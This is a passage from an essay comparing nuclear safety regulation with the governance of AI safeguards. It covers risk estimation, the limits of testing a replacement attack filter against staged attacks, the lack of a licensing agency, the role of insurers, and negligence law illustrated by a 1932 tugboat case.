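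Risk estimates are also much poorer for AI. NRC guidance treats a change as very small if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor per year, and engineers can at least attempt that calculation using decades of records on pumps and valves. Nobody can say to within a factor of ten how much a missing scanner raises the yearly chance of a disaster. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear compared with nuclear risks, but they think better catalogues of AI risks make it easier to borrow methods such as safety cases.

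The contrast with nuclear power is smaller for new designs. The NRC notes that advanced reactors often lack extensive experimental data when their developers first seek a licence, and that some developers build test reactors to collect it. AI developers could likewise screen changes by a measurable result, such as the share of staged attacks that the scanner catches. That share doesn't measure risk, because real attackers look for whatever the staged attacks left out, while the physical stresses on a reactor aren't aimed at its weak points. A replacement filter can therefore match the old one on every known attack and still be worse against new ones.

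The last difference is who enforces the rules. The NRC can suspend a licence, the FAA can ground an aircraft, and the FDA can keep a device off the market. No US agency licenses general-purpose AI models, so under a rule like 10 CFR 50.59, the manager would have nowhere to send the application. A company could give the role to its board or an outside evaluator, but it could later take the role away, which a nuclear operator cannot do to the NRC. Insurers might supply some of the missing pressure. Research that Kierans and colleagues cite found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern risk, not just by whether they meet the legal minimum. An insurer could require an AI company to give notice before removing any major safeguard as a condition of cover.

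Courts could also review a withdrawal under negligence law, in which American judges consider what was reasonable, not only what was customary. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost. A developer that ran a monitor for a year and then switched it off might be in a worse position than the tug's owner, since its own accounts would show that it could afford the monitor. But a court would consider this only after someone had been harmed and sued, and the damage might be more than the company could pay.
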